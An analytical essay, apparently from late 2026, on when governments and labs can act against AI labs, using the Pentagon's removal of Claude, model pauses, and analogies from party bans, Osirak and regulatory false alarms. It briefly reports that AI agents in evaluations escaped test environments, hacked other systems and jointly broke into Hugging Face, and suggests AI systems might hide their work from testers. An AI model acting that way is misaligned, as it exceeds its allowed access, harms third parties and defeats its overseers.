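Claude was reportedly the only advanced AI model on the department's classified networks when the dispute began. The software company Palantir had used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code to build parts of Maven, a system for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. One person familiar with the matter told reporters that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software, and a Pentagon technologist said some staff were "slow-rolling" the switch away from Claude (Air Force Times, 2026). The head of one government contractor estimated that certifying replacements for classified networks could take 12 to 18 months, according to Circlo.

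The military also reportedly used Claude in the war with Iran after Trump's order (Ticong, 2026, *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*). The phase-out period permitted this, but the timing was awkward. A 6 March memo let some units keep Claude for longer if they had "no viable alternative" for work critical to national security, according to Firstpost's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*.

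Hegseth's six-month deadline would have fallen on 27 August, but the March memo postponed it to 2 September and an April memo postponed it again to 29 September, Breaking Defense (2026) reported.

*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 11 September that the department was close to finishing the move on its classified systems. A month later, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). If so, the replacement took less than eight months, well below the contractor's estimate. But Palantir sells the system it had to rebuild, so it has a reason to reassure its customers. We also can't tell from Sankar's statement how much the work cost or whether staff now do their jobs less well.

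Agencies that had built less on Claude could remove it much faster. The Treasury did so within a week. The health department switched off its version and told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which suggests it didn't yet have a full list of what relied on Claude.

The department could replace Claude because other labs wanted the work. It signed agreements with seven other AI companies, and more than 1.3 million of its personnel had used its main AI platform, GenAI.mil, within five months (*Anthropic Remains Lone Holdout As Pentagon Signs Up Seven AI Firms*). By July the platform had almost 1.7 million users (Nextgov's *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users* (2026)). The department was therefore relying more on AI companies even as it removed one of them. It could drop a single lab fairly easily, but restricting all of them at once would have been much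 more disruptive.

Even a replaceable lab can become attractive again if it builds something its rivals don't have. On 7 April, less than six weeks after Trump's order, Anthropic announced that it would offer a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity. Ten days later, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on it. News reports around that time said NASA and the National Security Agency had begun to deploy Mythos.

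### Who defended Anthropic

Anthropic had an unusually wide range of supporters in court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs from 149 former judges, retired military officers, civil liberties groups, Catholic theologians, employees of OpenAI and Google, and several trade associations.

Most of these supporters had little to lose if the Pentagon stopped using Claude. Some objected on principle, as did the non-users who opposed a TikTok ban on free-speech grounds. Others feared the government could do the same to them. Trade associations told the court that contractors faced cancelled contracts and didn't know what to do about products that already contained work done with Claude.

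Hegseth's methods probably created some of these allies. He banned contractors from all business with Anthropic, which threatened companies that had no stake in the original disagreement. Technology companies would have had much less reason to object if he had let the contract end and bought another model. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted it with concerns about the government's actions, and Anthropic estimated that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

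Anthropic's supporters did not stop the Pentagon from removing Claude, though they may yet help to overturn the penalties.

### Two courts disagree

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge the designation in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled that they were illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She pointed out that a Pentagon official had told Amodei "we are very close here" the day after the formal designation, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. But her ruling left the department free to choose another supplier, as it always had been.

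On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority said the Pentagon could reasonably worry that an overly restricted model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

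The judges disagreed about whether a supply-chain risk requires bad intent. The majority said it depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the law for deceptive acts of subversion. CCIA warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling could make ordinary, openly agreed licence terms count as security risks. CCIA is a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, but Henderson raised much the same concern.

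On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court will probably agree.

The case gives little support to the idea that dependence on a lab prevents a government from acting against it, because the department relied on Claude during a war and removed it anyway. Dependence did slow the removal, which took about seven months, and the department moved the deadline twice. That would be a long wait if the model itself were dangerous, although the department might have acted faster in an emergency.

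It also shows that a government's power over labs can work against safety. If the ruling stands, other labs have a reason to drop restrictions that the government dislikes. Public pressure can have the opposite effect. OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, then added limits on surveillance after a backlash from the public and its own staff, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*.

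### Stopping models before release

In the second half of 2026, labs also stopped or delayed some of their own work. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for good results), according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). In September, a research model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

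OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief said the model had fallen short in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026). VandeHei and Allen report in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Anthropic recently postponed some releases and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks.

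In June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, which were already available, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. The government lifted both restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart's *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026).

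| Intervention | Overseer | Outside users affected | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pause in some reinforcement learning, August 2026 | OpenAI | None | Planned for two weeks |
| Pause in training and evaluating the strongest models, September 2026 | OpenAI | None | Lasted 11 days |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI | None | A later version came out in November |
| Delay in training the next model, autumn 2026 | Anthropic | None | Six weeks |
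| Suspension of Anthropic's newest models, June 2026 | Commerce Department | People and companies with access | Lifted within weeks |
| Removal of Claude from military systems, 2026 | Defense Department | Military staff and contractors | Took about seven months |
| First retirement of GPT-4o, August 2025 | OpenAI | ChatGPT users | Reversed within days |

GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-4o make the clearest comparison because OpenAI was the overseer in both cases. Nobody outside OpenAI had come to rely on GPT-6.1 Astra, so no customers could demand it back. With GPT-4o, OpenAI gave in to such demands within days and needed six months to try again.

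The other cases are harder to compare. Labs chose the pauses and kept them short, whereas the government imposed restrictions on labs that didn't want them. Ramzanali and Lenhart don't establish whether pressure from users helped end the June restrictions. We also know only about the pauses that labs disclosed, not about the times when staff asked for one and managers refused.

A lab that stops a model before release still loses revenue and may fall behind its rivals. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it lost only a month or two. A lab that expected to lose a year might decide differently.

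A model can also have users before its release, because a lab's own staff may rely on it for programming and research. If the lab uses its strongest model to build the next one, stopping it would slow down almost everything the lab does. An outside regulator could easily miss this dependency because it would not show up in sales figures.

Even overseers who act before release may be too late to prevent harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026).

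### Lawsuits and investigations

On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the break-in, alleging that inadequate safeguards made it foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI* (November 2026). The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December, Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg. Both companies had disclosed that their agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

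OpenAI's popularity didn't deter the eight states that sued in October, or California after them. A court can fine OpenAI or require better safeguards without taking ChatGPT away, so users have less reason to resist these lawsuits than a ban.

But starting a case is much easier than winning it. California's suit may take years, and OpenAI can keep growing in the meantime. The suit could also end in a settlement that OpenAI can easily afford.

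The European Commission may lack authority over AI companies' internal testing. Some lawyers argue that the European Union's AI Act exempts such testing as research, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026). If they are right, the Commission could intervene only once a model was close to reaching the market, and would miss much of the period when stopping it would be least disruptive.

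### Borrowing, contracts and elections

Governments may also hesitate to restrain AI labs because so much money depends on the labs. The largest cloud companies, which own many of the data centres that AI runs on, were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank of England warned that AI financing had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", so trouble in one place could spread more easily (Reuters, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, November 2026).

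If a government halted the training of large new models for a year, labs might rent fewer data centres, and investors who had lent money to build them could lose some of it. Share prices would probably fall too, including those of shares held by ordinary people's pension funds. A finance ministry could therefore oppose the halt even if its staff didn't use chatbots.

The size of this effect is uncertain. The biggest cloud companies have other profitable businesses, and restricting one lab would mostly move spending to its rivals. Financial trouble could also make labs easier to restrain, since a struggling company has less money for lawyers and lobbying. But Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a crash could let dominant companies absorb their competitors unless regulators act first. The government would then have fewer alternatives the next time it wanted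 to drop a supplier.

Government contracts tie governments more directly to the labs they oversee. When the Pentagon replaced Claude, it could turn to companies it had not yet offended. Each new system it builds on those companies' models gives it another reason to avoid a serious dispute with them.

AI companies also influence politics through election spending, but they have spent on both sides of the debate over regulation. Leading the Future, a political group that favours light regulation, raised $125 million in 2025, with money from Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who want stronger AI rules. A politician who votes to restrain labs may therefore attract some donors while angering others.

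Political groups also spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the November 2026 midterm elections, according to Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (November 2026). Labs didn't donate this money, and most of it presumably paid for showing the advertisements. The spending is weak evidence that politicians depend on any particular lab, because a campaign can make its videos with another company's model or with actors.

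### When labs ask for limits

Several leading labs have asked governments for restrictions. On 30 November 2026, Amodei called for laws requiring risk assessments, independent audits and outside evaluators inside labs. He also proposed that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases. The same day, Altman and Brockman argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call for a global agreement on human control, as VandeHei and Allen report.

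A lab could sincerely want this and still refuse to slow down alone. If every lab believes its rivals will continue, each may prefer to race, even if all would rather go slower together. A law could solve the problem by binding the rivals too. In that case, the lab would be the overseer's ally, and its growing political influence would make intervention easier.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning an industry uses regulation for its own benefit. He argues that large labs can afford audits and risk assessments, but small companies with many custom models can't.

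This objection applies much more to some proposals than to others. A $5 million audit would be trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars but would put a start-up out of business. Legislators could deal with that by applying the rule only to the most expensive models. A pause between models would mainly slow the leading labs. It could still help them if it also stopped their closest rivals from catching up, so even proposing a pause isn't clear evidence of selflessness.

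The labs' actions are somewhat better evidence than their statements, but those actions are mixed. OpenAI shelved a model, and Anthropic delayed its own training without any law requiring it. But OpenAI called for regulation in 2023 and opposed a specific bill, California's SB 1047, in 2024. The industry is also divided. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart.

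Congress has not yet passed the laws the labs requested. Amodei published his first appeal on 12 September, and the labs signed a voluntary agreement at the White House on 29 September. On 3 December, the White House said that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). The commitment problem remains, because a company can withdraw from a voluntary agreement once it becomes inconvenient. Some states have gone further, and Illinois will soon require the developers of the most advanced models to hire independent auditors.

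If the labs mean what they say, their resistance can't be the only thing preventing federal legislation. The government would also have to accept slower AI development, possible losses in financial markets and the risk of falling behind China. Congress could find out how serious the labs are by writing their proposals into a bill with an exemption for small companies and seeing which labs still supported it.

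## The historical record of acting early and acting late

Advanced AI labs are too new for anyone to know how an early or late intervention against one will look in thirty years. Governments have faced similar choices about political parties, foreign weapons programmes and suspected health hazards, and we know the outcomes of many of those cases.

### Banning a weak party

Political parties, like AI labs, gain defenders as they grow. If a government waits for proof that a party threatens democracy, there may be millions of voters who would resist a ban, but if it acts early, it may ban a party that would never have mattered.

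The German constitution allows a ban on parties that seek to undermine or abolish the country's "free democratic basic order". Either chamber of parliament or the federal government can apply for a ban, but only the Federal Constitutional Court can impose one. It has done so twice in 75 years, both times in the 1950s, according to Tageblatt's *Debatte über AfD-Verbot* (2026).

In 1956 the court banned the Communist Party of Germany (KPD), almost five years after the government applied. The party had become much weaker in the meantime, with its share of the vote falling from 5.7% in 1949 to 2.2% in 1953. The judges held that a party's aims could justify a ban even if it had no prospect of achieving them in the foreseeable future (Molier and Rijpkema 2018, *Germany's New Militant Democracy Regime*).

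Prosecutors brought cases against thousands of communists in the years around the ban, and in 1968 a new communist party legally replaced the banned one. The ban looks like a false alarm, because a party that had already lost most of its voters was probably not about to overthrow West German democracy.

In 2017 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court declined to ban the National Democratic Party (NPD), a far-right party with fewer than 6,000 members. The judges found that the party wanted to replace German democracy with an authoritarian, ethnically defined state and was working systematically towards that goal, but they saw no sign that it could succeed (*No prohibition of the National Democratic Party of Germany*, 2017). In more than fifty years, the party had never established itself permanently in a state parliament, and the parties in the federal and state parliaments refused to form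 coalitions with it.

The judges replaced the 1956 rule with a test they called "potentiality". The court must now see specific and weighty signs that the party could succeed, though success needn't be probable. It considers the party's members, money, election results, allies, public offices and methods. The European Court of Human Rights, which can review German bans, uses stricter wording.

| Test | What the court must find | Example |
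| --- | --- | --- |
| Aims alone | The party has a programme for fighting the democratic order, however weak it is | KPD, banned in 1956 |
| Potentiality | The party could possibly succeed | NPD, not banned in 2017 |
| Imminent threat | The risk to democracy is "sufficiently imminent" | Turkey's Welfare Party, whose ban the European court upheld in 2003 |

The German judges decided not to require proof of a concrete danger. In a passage that Molier and Rijpkema quote, the court reasoned that by the time such a danger arose, the party might be too strong for anyone to enforce the ban. The court would still have its formal authority, but the state would be unable to carry out the ruling.

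Under the potentiality test, a ban is unlawful while a party is too weak to matter, which is also when a ban would meet the least resistance. The government has to act after the party becomes a plausible threat but before it becomes too strong to ban, and the government may not recognise either point at the time.

Preparing a ban can also deprive the government of evidence. The first case against the NPD collapsed in 2003 because the intelligence services had informants among the party's leaders, which made it hard to tell the party's own conduct from the state's. Before applying again, the authorities had to stop using informants at that level.

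Hogan (2022), in *Analyzing The Risk Thresholds For Banning Political Parties After NPD II*, warns that early bans are easier to misuse. A judgement about what a party might do is partly speculative, so a governing majority could use it to remove a rival. Hogan thinks Germany can accept this risk because its rule is narrow and politicians have little influence over its judges. He considers the imminent-threat test safer for countries with broader rules or weaker courts.

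### Weighing the danger against the side effects

A government can decide when to ban a party by considering the risk to democracy or the side effects of the ban, such as pushing supporters underground or towards violence. Molier and Rijpkema point out that both are reasons not to wait until the party is in government. But when a party is still growing, one can be a reason to ban it now and the other a reason to wait.

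Suppose an antidemocratic party holds 15 of the 100 seats in a parliament, and no other party will work with it. The party can't pass a law on its own, so a government concerned only with the risk to democracy can wait. But the party already has many loyal supporters who might resist a ban, so a government concerned with the side effects of a ban might conclude that it should have acted years earlier.

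A regulator could face the same conflict over an AI lab. The lab's models might be too weak to cause a catastrophe while most hospitals already depend on them. The regulator would have reason to wait because the current risk is low, but also reason to hurry because dependence is growing.

Germany has since added a milder option, a 2017 constitutional amendment that lets the court cut off state funding to a party that opposes the democratic order but is too weak to ban. In 2024 the court excluded the NPD, by then renamed Die Heimat, from funding for six years. The party can still campaign, so the measure does less harm than a ban if the judges have overestimated the danger.

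### The argument over the AfD

Germans are now debating whether to ban the Alternative for Germany (AfD), a right-wing party that leads the national polls. It began in 2013 as an opponent of the euro. Several states' domestic intelligence agencies classify it as right-wing extremist, a label the party rejects.

The AfD won 20.8% of the vote in Germany's 2025 federal election. In September 2026 it won 43.8% in the eastern state of Saxony-Anhalt, according to the news agency report *Merz* (2026). A poll in early December put the party at 27% nationally, seven points ahead of Chancellor Friedrich Merz's conservatives (fuldainfo, *Infratest*, 2026). The AfD's candidate in Saxony-Anhalt, Ulrich Siegmund, hopes to become its first state premier on 8 December, but the party lacks enough votes in the state parliament (*Keine Mehrheit für AfD-Mann Siegmund in Sicht*).

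Supporters of banning the AfD argue that time is running out. In August 2026, more than a thousand lawyers called for proceedings to begin at once, arguing that the party's policies violate human dignity and democratic principles. The broadcaster ntv reported their appeal under the words "act before it is too late" (*Über 1000 Juristen fordern Verbotsverfahren gegen die AfD* (2026)). The federal justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, urged the government in December to prepare a case (*Hubig dringt auf Vorbereitung eines AfD-Verbots* (2026)).

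Merz doubts a case to ban the AfD would succeed, and says a ban wouldn't solve the problems the party's voters see in Germany. The premier of Hesse, Boris Rhein, warns that proceedings could take years and still fail. Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot* reports that Bavaria's premier, Markus Söder, fears proceedings would make the AfD a martyr. The legal scholar Frauke Rostalski argues that excluding the party instead of answering its arguments could damage public trust in the state. In a May 2026 poll, 47% of Germans opposed a ban, 38% supported one and 15% were undecided.

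The AfD is so large that it would probably pass the potentiality test. The harder legal question is whether its aims and conduct meet the constitution's other requirements for a ban. Its size has also made a ban much more disruptive. Members of parliament lose their seats if the court bans their party, so a ban would remove about 150 people from the federal parliament and leave more than a fifth of the electorate without the representatives they chose.

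As with GPT-4o, growth brought the AfD more opponents as well as more allies. Its victory in Saxony-Anhalt prompted Hendrik Wüst, a conservative state premier, to call for experts to review the party. But Hubig said in November that the federal government could decide on a case only by consensus (*Hubig wirbt in Bundesregierung für AfD-Verbotsprüfung* (2026)), so Merz's party can prevent the government from applying for a ban.

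Cem Özdemir, the premier of Baden-Württemberg, and Boris Pistorius, the federal defence minister, propose a narrower case focused on the party's branches in four eastern states. This would affect fewer voters, but those states are among the party's strongest.

Germany's AfD became more radical as it grew, so if the state had tried to ban the party while it was small, the evidence would have been weaker. There may never have been a time when the case was strong and a ban would have been easy.

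### Turkey's banned party and its successor

Turkey banned the Islamist Welfare Party, known as Refah, late, after it had already governed. The party came first in the 1995 election with 21% of the vote and led a coalition government from June 1996. Its prime minister resigned a year later under pressure from the army, and the Turkish Constitutional Court dissolved the party in January 1998.

The European Court of Human Rights upheld the decision in 2003. It reasoned that Refah could realistically have governed without coalition partners, and so carried out its programme. According to Molier and Rijpkema, the judges declined to criticise Turkey either for not acting earlier, when action might have been premature, or for not waiting until the party had seized power.

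By then, Refah's politicians had regrouped. Many joined a successor party, which the Turkish court banned in 2001. Later that year, one group of them founded the Justice and Development Party (AKP), led by Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, a former Refah mayor of Istanbul. In November 2002, less than five years after the ban on Refah, the AKP won 34% of the vote and almost two-thirds of the seats. This gave former Refah politicians far more power than they had before the ban.

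The ban doesn't explain all of this. A severe economic crisis in 2001 had discredited the established parties, and a rule that parties needed 10% of the vote to win seats kept most of them out of parliament. The AKP had also dropped much of Refah's programme and campaigned to join the European Union. The ban may have persuaded the AKP's founders to moderate their positions, at least for some years.

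In 2008 Turkey's chief prosecutor asked the Constitutional Court to close the governing party, the AKP, which had won 47% of the vote the previous year. Six of the eleven judges voted to close it, one fewer than the law required. The court halved the party's state funding instead.

The AKP then won a 2010 referendum on constitutional amendments that, among other things, enlarged the court from 11 judges to 17. The government had other reasons to want control over the judiciary, so it might have enlarged the court anyway. But the AKP had learned from the closure case that the court was a threat, and it had enough votes to respond. A failed intervention against a strong opponent can therefore leave the overseer weaker than if it had done nothing.

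Bans don't always backfire. Spain's Supreme Court banned the Basque party Batasuna in 2003 because of its links to the armed group ETA. ETA ended its armed campaign in 2011, and in 2012 Spain's Constitutional Court legalised a new Basque party that rejected violence. Police operations had also weakened ETA, so the ban only partly explains the outcome. Unlike the Turkish bans, it left politicians a clear way to return if they gave up the conduct that had led to the ban.

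### Drastic resistance in Venezuela

The method of intervening can matter as much as the timing. *Opposition at the Margins* (Gamboa, 2017) compares two elected presidents who tried to weaken the checks on their power. Hugo Chávez succeeded in Venezuela, while Álvaro Uribe largely failed in Colombia. Opposition politicians, legislators and judges were the overseers in both countries.

Gamboa drew on newspapers, congressional archives and 88 interviews with politicians, judges, journalists and academics. She argues that the usual explanations don't account for the difference. Chávez and Uribe both took office during a crisis, in countries with weakened traditional parties and decades of democratic history. Uribe was also more popular than Chávez between 2001 and 2003, when a struggling economy had badly damaged Chávez's support.

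Gamboa classifies opposition by its methods and its goals. Institutional methods use courts, elections and the legislature, while extra-institutional methods include strikes, boycotts, protests and coups. Goals are moderate if the opposition wants to block the president's reforms and radical if it wants to remove the president before the term ends.

She finds that extra-institutional methods are harmful when combined with a radical goal. Because the president was elected and the country is still a democracy, people at home and abroad see the attempt as unjustified. The president can then jail or dismiss opponents with little political damage and win support for more aggressive reforms.

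Venezuela's opposition made this mistake. In April 2002 a coup removed President Hugo Chávez for about two days, and afterwards he could remove disloyal officers from the army. A strike centred on the state oil company began that December and lasted about two months, after which he dismissed around 18,000 oil workers. In 2005 the main opposition parties boycotted the legislative election, which left his supporters with every seat.

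The opposition still had something to lose. In August 2002, four months after the coup, the supreme court refused to try four senior officers for it. Two years later, Chávez's majority in the legislature enlarged the court from 20 judges to 32 and filled the new seats.

Colombia's opposition was small, but it stayed in congress and used procedure to delay Uribe's bills. These delays gave the public more time to examine the bills and protected some independent judges. When Uribe's supporters tried to let him run for a third term, the Constitutional Court stopped them in 2010, citing irregularities in the campaign for a referendum and in the passage of the bill. Uribe accepted the ruling.

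Gamboa's account gives overseers some reason for hope, because opponents have several chances to respond when a president gathers power step by step. It also suggests that even modest early action can help, since a delay that seems to achieve little may preserve a court or committee that matters years later.

Comparing only two countries makes it hard to isolate the effect of strategy. Chávez had already introduced a new constitution in 1999, so his opponents may have chosen drastic methods because they had less faith in the institutions that remained. High oil prices later paid for popular social programmes. The Colombian strategy could also have failed against a president who ignored the courts.

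Gamboa has since warned against waiting, too, saying in a 2026 interview, ECPS's *By the Time the Authoritarian Threat Becomes Evident*, that it is usually too late once the threat is evident. Her later research on Venezuela's 2024 election found that an opposition can win a vote under a highly authoritarian government and still fail to take power, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Lessons from Venezuela's democratic collapse*. She suggests that combining institutional and other methods would probably have been more effective.

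### Bombing a reactor before it starts

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built nuclear reactor near Baghdad that was nearly ready to operate. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. The Israeli government said it couldn't wait, because bombing a working reactor could spread radioactive material over the city. The chance to intervene was therefore about to end, even though Israel's aircraft could have hit the reactor just as easily a year later.

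The strike destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor but probably increased Iraq's determination to build a bomb. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer examined new Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) and found that Iraq had been interested in nuclear weapons before the strike but had no dedicated programme to make them. Afterwards, Saddam Hussein set up a secret weapons programme and released a leading physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention to work on it.

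The new programme used enriched uranium instead of plutonium. This route was slower and more difficult but easier to hide. French technicians and international inspectors would have had access to Osirak, whereas the inspectors who visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites throughout the 1980s missed the secret work. By Braut-Hegghammer's account, a decade after the strike Iraq was close to being able to build a nuclear weapon.

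Defenders of the strike reply that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. If Osirak had survived, Saddam might have started a weapons programme anyway and had an easier route to plutonium, though nobody can test this. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme. A second chance to intervene can therefore arise for unrelated reasons, but Israel couldn't have counted on Iraq invading Kuwait.

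### The false alarm of 2003

The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003, mainly on the grounds that it had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. The Bush administration called its policy preemptive, but its argument was largely preventive, because officials warned that waiting would let Iraq become more dangerous.

The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, reported in 2004 that Iraq had no stockpiles of these weapons. Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed most of its chemical weapons in 1991. The danger that the invading governments described therefore did not exist. A future danger was possible, because the group also concluded that Saddam had hoped to restore some of these capabilities once international sanctions ended.

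Iraq Body Count recorded more than 100,000 civilian deaths from the war and the violence that followed by the end of 2011. Waiting would also have produced better evidence. United Nations inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002, and less than two weeks before the invasion the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The invasion forced the inspectors to leave before they could finish.

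The Osirak strike may have contributed indirectly to this mistake. It pushed Iraq's nuclear work into secrecy, and American intelligence agencies badly underestimated it before 1991. A US presidential commission reported in 2005 that this failure had made analysts more inclined to assume the worst afterward. An early intervention that makes the overseen party harder to observe can lead later overseers to miss a real danger and then overreact by suspecting one that doesn't exist.

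The false alarm over Iraq also made a later intervention harder. In August 2013, after a chemical attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus, the British Parliament voted 285 to 272 against military action in Syria. Syria did have chemical weapons, but Prime Minister David Cameron told members that Iraq had poisoned public opinion. Some members had other reasons to vote against a strike, but this kind of lost credibility raises the threshold for acting early.

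### Counting regulatory false alarms

Individual wars and party bans can't show how common false alarms are. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) examines 88 cases that people had described as false alarms, found through a literature search and interviews with experts. It accepts only four of them as real false alarms.

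They did not count a case as a false alarm if they judged the risk to be real, if scientists had not settled the question, or if no regulator had acted. They also excluded cases in which critics had considered only one of several possible harms, or in which a rule reduced one risk but increased another. They concluded that fear of false alarms was not a reasonable argument against taking precautions.

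One of the four cases they accepted was the American response to swine flu in 1976. After an outbreak at an army base in New Jersey, the government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can lead to paralysis, for every 100,000 people who received it. Officials stopped the programme after about ten weeks.

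In 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed banning the artificial sweetener saccharin because high doses had caused bladder tumours in rats. No other artificial sweetener was then legally on sale in the US, and dieters and people with diabetes protested. Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label instead. Researchers later found that the tumours arose through a process that doesn't occur in people, and Congress removed the label requirement in 2000.

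Saccharin's users defended it much as people later defended GPT-4o, and saccharin's users turned out to be right. They had no special knowledge of how saccharin affected rat bladders, and many would probably have protested just as hard if it had been dangerous to people. But their protests made a mistaken ban harder to impose. Overseers can easily forget that resistance to an intervention has some value when the evidence for intervening is weak.

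The remaining two cases were food irradiation, as a risk to consumers' health, and southern corn leaf blight, a disease of maize.

The four out of 88 (about 5%) can't be used to estimate the share of all precautions that are unnecessary, because Hansen and colleagues started with cases that somebody had complained about, rather than a full list or random sample of precautions. Critics of regulation had good reason to choose their best examples, so the small number that survived does weaken their argument. But many needless rules may be missing from the list because they were too minor or too old for anyone to write about.

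The definition also made false alarms hard to find. A precaution against an uncertain risk didn't count as one, even if decades of research had found no harm. A rule that caused more harm than it prevented could be classed as a trade-off between risks instead, though an overseer deciding whether to act would still care about that harm.

Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, made a further criticism in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007). He welcomed the attempt to count false alarms but argued that the review had called many uncertain risks real without showing that they caused harm. For example, it treated some statistical associations as known causes and some deliberately cautious regulatory estimates as true values. Such criteria would produce a low count even if false alarms were common.

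The review is therefore good evidence that people often call a precaution a false alarm too soon, but it doesn't reliably show how often overseers should expect to be wrong. Even a reliable false-alarm rate of 5% wouldn't prove that regulators had acted well, because a regulator that faces severe dangers and raises so few false alarms is probably waiting too long.

### Applying these cases to AI

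The party bans and the Osirak strike both left people and knowledge in place. Refah's politicians founded new parties, and Iraq's physicists began work at other sites. A government that closed an AI lab would face the same problem, since its researchers could move to another country or to a rival, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023. Withdrawing a single model is different because a developer that keeps the only copies can delete them, and users can't rebuild it.

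AI development is also harder to hide than Iraq's enrichment work, at least for now, because training the most advanced models takes large data centres full of specialised chips. But a rule could reduce what regulators can see. If it restricted only public releases, for example, a lab might keep its strongest models for its own staff, and outsiders would have fewer chances to notice faults.

Some of the reasons for caution are weaker for AI. A party ban restricts people's right to choose their government and a preventive war kills people, while delaying a new model does neither. An overseer of AI can therefore justify acting on weaker evidence than a court that bans a party or a government that starts a war. Hogan's concern about misuse still applies, since a federal judge in California ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism.

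The KPD case lasted almost five years and the second NPD case about three. Several generations of AI models could come and go in that time. An overseer of AI therefore has less time to gather evidence, but it can also decide again with each release, a little like the repeated chances that Gamboa describes.

Gamboa's warning about drastic methods applies less well to AI labs. OpenAI's directors had a radical goal when they fired Sam Altman, but they used their legal authority to do it. Under Gamboa's theory, that combination is much safer than a coup, yet their attempt failed within days. Elected presidents depend on appearing democratic, which helps protect opponents who follow the rules. A lab's staff and investors may care much less about whether its board followed the rules.

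The health cases also differ from AI because saccharin couldn't detect that researchers were testing it, and viruses have no lobbyists. Saddam's government hid its work, as some AI systems might, so the record on weapons inspections may be a better guide to how evidence can mislead. Neither these cases nor any others in history involved a danger that could have ended civilisation.

People also remember disasters better than needless precautions. Disasters lead to lawsuits and official inquiries and have identifiable victims, while few people study the higher prices an unnecessary rule causes or the inventions it prevents.

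Suppose experts issue 100 warnings, 20 of them correct, and overseers act on half of the correct warnings and half of the mistaken ones. They will miss 10 real dangers and take 40 needless precautions. If historians record nine in ten of the disasters but only one in ten of the needless precautions, their books will contain nine disasters and four false alarms. Readers will conclude that overseers usually act too late, although overseers took needless precautions four times as often as they missed real dangers. The tobacco, lead and asbestos cases that people often cite in debates about AI come from a record skewed in this way.

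People can also fail to credit precautions that worked. Before 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars correcting software that stored years as two digits. Very little went wrong on 1 January, and many people decided that the danger had been exaggerated. Countries that had spent much less also had few serious failures, which supports that view, but they relied less on computers and could use repairs that others had paid for. It is still hard to say how much of the work was necessary.

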